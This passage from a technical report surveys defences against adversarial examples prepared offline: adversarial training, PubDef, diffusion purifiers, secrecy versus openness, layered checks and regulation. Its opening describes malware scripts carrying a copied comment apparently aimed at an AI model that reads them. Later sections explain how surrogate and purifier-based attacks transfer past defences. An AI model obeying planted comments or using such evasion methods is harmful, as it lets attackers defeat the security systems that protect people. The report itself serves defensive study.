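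The technique has already spread by copying. The earliest of the four families, FRUITSHELL, is a simple script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its message is a two-line comment that has no effect when the script runs. Over the 15 months after the script first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL. The actors had copied only the comment, which they could use without knowing anything about the model that would read it.

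## Which defences work against inputs prepared offline?

Query monitoring can do little about a single input that an attacker finished offline. The defender can train the model to resist altered inputs or clean each input before the model receives it. If both fail, the rest of the system can still limit the damage from one wrong answer.

### Adversarial training

Researchers have tested adversarial training more than any other defence. Mądry and colleagues express it as one optimisation problem inside another:

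minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + r, y) ], with every entry of r between −ε and ε.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the average is over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's optimization problem. The developer approximates it by running an attack such as PGD on each batch of training images, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The attack on the next batch targets the updated model.

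If the loss on an image is small for every permitted change, none of those changes can alter the model's answer. This holds whether the attacker computed the change on the target or on a surrogate, so a model that achieved this for every image would also resist transferred attacks. Real models fall well short of that. PGD finds only an approximate maximum of the loss, and a low loss on the training images doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network has to be much larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

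The linear classifier with 10,000 inputs shows why resistance can reduce accuracy. A change of 0.01 to each input lowers its total by 1.0, twice the margin of 0.5. Suppose a second classifier uses only the 2,000 most informative inputs and has a margin of 0.3. The attacker can lower its total by only 0.2, so the label doesn't change. But this classifier loses any information in the other 8,000 inputs, so it will mislabel some ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues describe such discarded inputs as useful but fragile features.

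Papers on robust models rarely report how much accuracy these models lose on unaltered images, so Bunzel calculated the loss for the 186 models on RobustBench. He compared each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

| Test | Robust models | Mean accuracy on unaltered images, per cent | Mean loss against an ordinary model, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 steps per value | 98 | 87.5 | 7.6 |
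| CIFAR-10, limit on straight-line distance | 20 | 91.8 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8 steps per value | 38 | 66.6 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, up to 4 steps per value | 30 | 73.1 | 8.5 |

For about half the models, all of them in the CIFAR tests, Bunzel had to use an ordinary model of a related design for comparison. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. The ImageNet results ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. His ordinary ImageNet models were trained with an older recipe, so a company that gave up a well-trained modern model would probably lose more than the table shows.

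### Training on examples from other models

Early attempts to scale adversarial training to ImageNet used a single-step attack because running a multi-step attack on every training image takes a lot of computation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that the resulting models were less robust than they appeared. A single-step attack on one such model, a version of Inception v3, produced an error rate of 26.6 per cent. Examples made on an undefended Inception v4 produced an error rate of 36.3 per cent on the same model, even though an attacker with the model's own gradients should do better than one without them.

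The model had learned to weaken the attack. Its loss curved so sharply near each training image that the gradient there was a poor direction for the attack to follow. When Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step before computing the gradient, the model's error rate rose to 64.8 per cent.

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its altered training images from fixed, pretrained networks. The model in training can't weaken those attacks by curving its own loss surface, so it has to learn to classify the images correctly. The tests used attacks from networks that had played no part in the training, and each pixel value could change by up to about 16 levels on the 0–255 scale. The worst of these attacks gave an undefended Inception ResNet v2 an error rate of 44.4 per cent. Single-step adversarial training reduced this to 34.5 per cent, and adding the other networks' examples reduced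 it to 27.0 per cent. The error rate on unaltered images rose only from 19.6 to 20.2 per cent.

Anyone with the model's parameters could still fool it with multi-step attacks. The transferred attacks were also weak by later standards. The most successful used a single step, and none used random resizing or the other techniques that have since improved transfer, so 27.0 per cent probably underestimates what a current attacker could achieve.

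### Training against public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defends only against attacks that other measures can't stop. It assumes that the owner keeps the model's parameters secret and blocks query-based searches. The remaining attacker downloads a public model for the same task, computes an adversarial example on it and submits that example to the owner's model. This attacker cannot train or adapt a surrogate.

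An attacker choosing from 24 public models and 11 attack methods has 264 possible combinations. The defender could train a separate model against each of several surrogates and choose among them at random, but in a small test with four surrogates, the best such mixture was right only 73 per cent of the time. A single model trained against all four together was right at least 90 per cent of the time, whichever surrogate the attacker used.

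PubDef therefore trains a single model, using only PGD and three or four surrogates. Which surrogates it uses matters more than how many. Public models fall into groups according to whether they were trained normally, adversarially under one of two distance measures, or to withstand ordinary damage such as blur. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the surrogate trained to withstand damage lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 percentage points, while training on all 24 models instead of four raised it by only about one point.

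The table gives accuracy in per cent, assuming the attacker always picks the most successful of the 264 combinations. The adversarially trained models are the best models of the same network design that RobustBench listed at the time.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
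| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. If a share a of all inputs are attacks and every error costs the same, the defence pays off when

a × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − a) × (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs).

On ImageNet, adversarial training is worthwhile only if at least about a third of all inputs are attacks. For PubDef the threshold is about 3 per cent. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, the thresholds fall to about 0.5 per cent for adversarial training and 0.03 per cent for PubDef. A photo-sorting service would have little reason to accept the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, but a filter for forbidden images might.

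PubDef held up well against attacks it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging of these lowered accuracy by 1.7 points more than the attacks used in training, and on ImageNet the difference was 7.6 points. Examples made on several surrogates together were no more effective than those made on the best single surrogate.

PubDef fails when its assumptions don't hold. An attacker who has the model's parameters can reduce its accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, a query-based attack reduced accuracy to 8.8 per cent within 1,000 queries. Adding random noise to each query raised accuracy under this attack to between 75.6 and 79.8 per cent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to between 92.6 and 88.9 per cent, which removes much of PubDef's advantage.

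PubDef's weakest assumption is that attackers won't train their own surrogate models. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could, but Mao and colleagues used only about 500 photographs per class to train surrogates for attacking commercial services. PubDef is best suited to a common task with many public models, where a casual attacker would simply download one.

### Strong defences against black-box attacks

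Most papers on transfer test their attacks on undefended models. *RobustBlack* instead tried 13 black-box attacks, some of which also query the target, on two versions of ResNet-50 with a budget of 4 steps. Three attacks fooled the ordinary version more than 80 per cent of the time. None exceeded 17 per cent on the version with standard adversarial training.

The researchers then tested models from across the RobustBench leaderboard. The table gives success rates in per cent. AutoAttack uses the target's parameters, LGV uses only an ordinary surrogate, BASES combines ten surrogates with queries, and Square Attack uses only queries.

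| Target | AutoAttack | LGV | BASES | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 50.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-50, standard adversarial training | 43.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 16.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, heavier training | 28.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Swin-L, heavier training | 26.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 8.7 |

The heavier training adds large-scale pretraining and many random changes to the images. It helps against every attack in the table, but attacks from ordinary surrogates already rarely transferred after standard adversarial training. A developer worried only about those attacks would gain little from the larger models.

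One of the tested models, which blends an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, ranked second in resistance to AutoAttack. Yet several black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with only standard adversarial training. The likely reason is that its ordinary network has the same weaknesses as the attackers' ordinary surrogates. Bunzel found that MixedNUTS, a model of the same type, lost the least accuracy relative to the best ordinary model among the 98 models in the 8-step CIFAR-10 test. Blending recovers accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it may also bring back some of the vulnerability to transfer.

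Attackers can also choose a robust surrogate, which raised the success rate of BASES against Swin-L from 1.3 to 12.6 per cent, the highest against that model in the comparison. On average, robust surrogates raised success by about 6 points against robust targets but lowered it by about 35 points against an ordinary one. Attackers therefore gain from knowing whether the target is robust, though a strong defence still stops most attempts at this budget. A defence that withstands small changes can fail against larger ones. At a larger budget of 16, the mildly robust targets in *Defense That Attacks* kept only 13 per cent accuracy against attacks prepared on robust surrogates.

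### Cleaning the input first

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and processes every input before the classifier receives it. If f is the classifier and g is the purifier, the system returns f(g(x)) instead of f(x). A simple purifier blurs or compresses the image, which often destroys a fine adversarial pattern.

Newer purifiers use diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into realistic pictures. The best known, DiffPure, adds a small amount of noise to the image, then runs the generator to recover a clean version, as *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) explains. The added noise masks the faint perturbation, and the generator should remove both. A company can add such a purifier to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier.

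DiffPure's measured robustness has fallen each time someone attacked it more carefully. The original paper reported 71.29 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. A 2023 test lowered this to 51.13 per cent, and *ADBM* (2024) lowered it to 45.83 per cent with an attack better adapted to the purifier. The defence was the same throughout, so the first figure was high mostly because the early attacks were weak.

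Diffusion purifiers are hard to attack properly because their randomness produces a different gradient for the same image on each run, and their many steps mean that computing an exact gradient takes a lot of memory and time. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty of testing them to this combination. A tester can deal with the randomness by averaging gradients over several runs, as Athalye and colleagues did for different camera views, but this multiplies the computation required.

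A common shortcut is to compute the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that this works fairly well on blurring and compression, which change the image little, but poorly on diffusion purifiers, which redraw parts of even a clean image. A developer who tested a diffusion purifier only with this shortcut would overestimate its robustness.

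Thorough tests take a lot of computing even on a small scale. *Keep It Real* (2025) used two high-end processors for two days to attack a weakened diffusion purifier on 64 images that were initially classified correctly, and worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1 per cent. Some of the errors may have been chance, because a random purifier occasionally spoils an unaltered image. If that happened on 2 per cent of runs, 100 runs on the same image would produce at least one error 87 per cent of the time. Only an attacker who can resubmit an image benefits from such errors.

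### How one weakness exposes related defences

An offline attacker can't adapt to a private purifier directly, but may be able to adapt to a public one. *Shared Vulnerabilities* tested this on eight purifiers, from a simple blur to DiffPure and several later diffusion methods. The attack optimised each image with a budget of 4 through a small, three-step public diffusion purifier, then sent it unchanged to the other purifiers.

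Across the eight purifiers, an attack that ignored them succeeded 16 per cent of the time on average, while the attack through the public purifier averaged 79 per cent and did no worse than 58 per cent on any of them. The purifiers themselves caused errors on 2 to 13 per cent of unaltered images, too few to explain the difference. Switching between these purifiers at random would offer little protection, because the same image gets past most of them.

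The attacker had a large advantage in this experiment because the surrogate and the target had the same classifier behind the purifier. The shared classifier alone wasn't enough for the attack to transfer well, since an attack prepared with a simple blur instead of a purifier fooled DiffPure only 7 per cent of the time. But a real attacker would usually have to guess the classifier too. At this budget, the best of seven attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary classifiers 14 per cent of the time. The 79 per cent figure therefore applies to a company that puts a private purifier in front of a public classifier.

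Among adversarially trained classifiers, the risk is much smaller in absolute terms. The paper's examples transferred between four such models 5.8 per cent of the time on average, while direct attacks on the same models succeeded between 14 and 42 per cent of the time, so transfer within this group is strong only relative to direct attacks. Among robust image encoders for multimodal models, transfer worked almost as often as direct attack. An image computed on one encoder fooled a system with another 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent for a direct attack on the second system.

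These results also show that the choice of surrogate can mislead a developer who is testing a robust model. Ordinary PGD examples from a normally trained ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4 per cent of the time. Examples from robust models with quite different designs fooled it about 7 per cent of the time, and a direct attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time. A developer who used only the normally trained ResNet-50 as a surrogate, reasonably assuming that the same design would match best, would have underestimated the transfer risk by a factor of more than fifteen.

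### Secrecy and openness

If attackers do best when their surrogate is robust in the same way as the target, a company might gain by hiding whether it has defended its model. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much. They ran nine transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 181 models as surrogates or targets, and treated the choice of model as a game in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

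The table shows one of these games, with an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet. Each entry is the target's error rate in per cent.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A company that announces whether its model is defended should defend it. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41 per cent. If the company keeps the choice secret, it can lower the expected error rate slightly, to 36.07 per cent, by using an undefended model about 22 per cent of the time. An attacker who always assumed a defended target would then sometimes be wrong.

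Secrecy thus gains the defender 0.34 percentage points in this game. It helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. These gains support Fenaux and colleagues' argument that openness can harm security, but they are tiny, and a company would have to deploy an undefended model some of the time to get them. The game also ignores accuracy on ordinary inputs, which for many companies is the main reason to leave a model undefended.

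They also tested whether more robust surrogates produce better attacks. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by resistance to AutoAttack, picked one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack the others. The correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5 for all nine attacks. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, and the test could also miss a real effect of moderate size. But the attacker doesn't seem to need the most robust model available. Against a defended target, even the weakest defended surrogate did better on average than an undefended one.

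Hiding a model's parameters protects it far more than hiding the existence of a defence. PubDef's accuracy drops to zero when the attacker has its parameters, and Nasr and colleagues could prepare their attack on Gmail because Google had published the parameters it was using. The network that Mądry and colleagues defended was about 14 percentage points more accurate against attacks prepared on a separately trained copy than against direct attacks.

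However, outside testing can show that a defence is much weaker than reported. DiffPure's reported accuracy fell by 25 points after other researchers examined it, and Croce and Hein lowered the reported accuracy of 13 models by more than ten points each. Both corrections are many times larger than the gain from secrecy in the games. A company that hides its defence from everyone may be relying on an accuracy figure as inflated as DiffPure's first one, and a determined attacker could be the first to discover the error.

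Openness can also produce better defences. Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their networks. Tramèr and colleagues released their model after it came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 contest, and most of the leading final entries built on it. The overall winner averaged 95.3 per cent accuracy but fell to 11.8 per cent against some attacks. An entry that added random changes to the released model kept at least 53.6 per cent accuracy against every attack, including those aimed at the released model.

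A company can describe its method and let outside testers attack the model under agreement while keeping the deployed parameters private. But if a product runs on customers' own devices, somebody will eventually extract the parameters, so it needs a defence that survives a direct attack.

### Measures around the model

MITRE's ATLAS pairs its attack techniques with mitigations. For altered inputs, these include hardening the model, combining several models, cleaning or screening inputs, using more than one kind of sensor, and limiting what an organisation publishes about its systems. The catalogue doesn't rank them by how well they work, and the evidence for them is uneven. Its examples of hardening include adversarial training and distillation, although Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation in 2016. A year later they bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples.

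Using several models or sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. If an attack fools each of two detectors 30 per cent of the time, independently, it fools both 9 per cent of the time. If the detectors share a weakness, as the eight purifiers did, the figure could be close to 30 per cent. A camera and a radar are more likely to fail for different reasons than two cameras are, because a printed pattern doesn't affect the radar. But radar can't read a speed limit sign, so a second sensor protects only the judgements that both sensors can make.

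The rule for combining two detectors' answers also affects which attacks succeed. If a car accepts a stop sign when either detector reports one, an attacker has to fool both to hide a real sign, but only one to create a false sign. If each detector is fooled 30 per cent of the time, independently of the other, hiding a sign succeeds 9 per cent of the time and creating one succeeds 51 per cent of the time. Requiring both detectors to report the sign reverses these figures. Cars that remember signs face the same trade-off, and a designer has to decide whether missing a real sign or accepting a false one is more dangerous.

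Checking an input against information the attacker can't alter is often a stronger defence than examining the same input again, as the price check for shopping agents showed. Identity checks could likewise compare an applicant with an existing government record instead of a licence the applicant supplies.

If people review only the cases a model is unsure about, as with the phishing detector studied by Apruzzese and colleagues, offline attackers can avoid review with inputs that the model confidently misclassifies. Having people also review a random sample of confident answers, and every decision above a certain value, would catch some of these inputs. Reviewers should also check the facts of a case instead of looking for signs of tampering, which even forewarned volunteers often missed in the tests of M-Attack-V2.

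The owner can also limit what a single output can trigger. A shopping agent might fill a basket but need approval to pay, and a mail system could send a file to two specialised scanners when a routing error would be harmful. ATLAS recommends human approval for the actions of AI agents. Such limits slow the system down and annoy honest users, so they make most sense for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. They work against offline attacks even when nobody recognises the altered input or knows which surrogate was used to produce it.

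### Official guidance and law

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, names three kinds of defence that have remained effective against evasion: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size will alter the result. Formal verification proves a similar property from the network's parameters. Both take a lot of computation on large models, and NIST warns that increasing robustness usually reduces accuracy.

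Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack and prescribes no particular defence. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars are largely outside Article 15 because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-approval rules.
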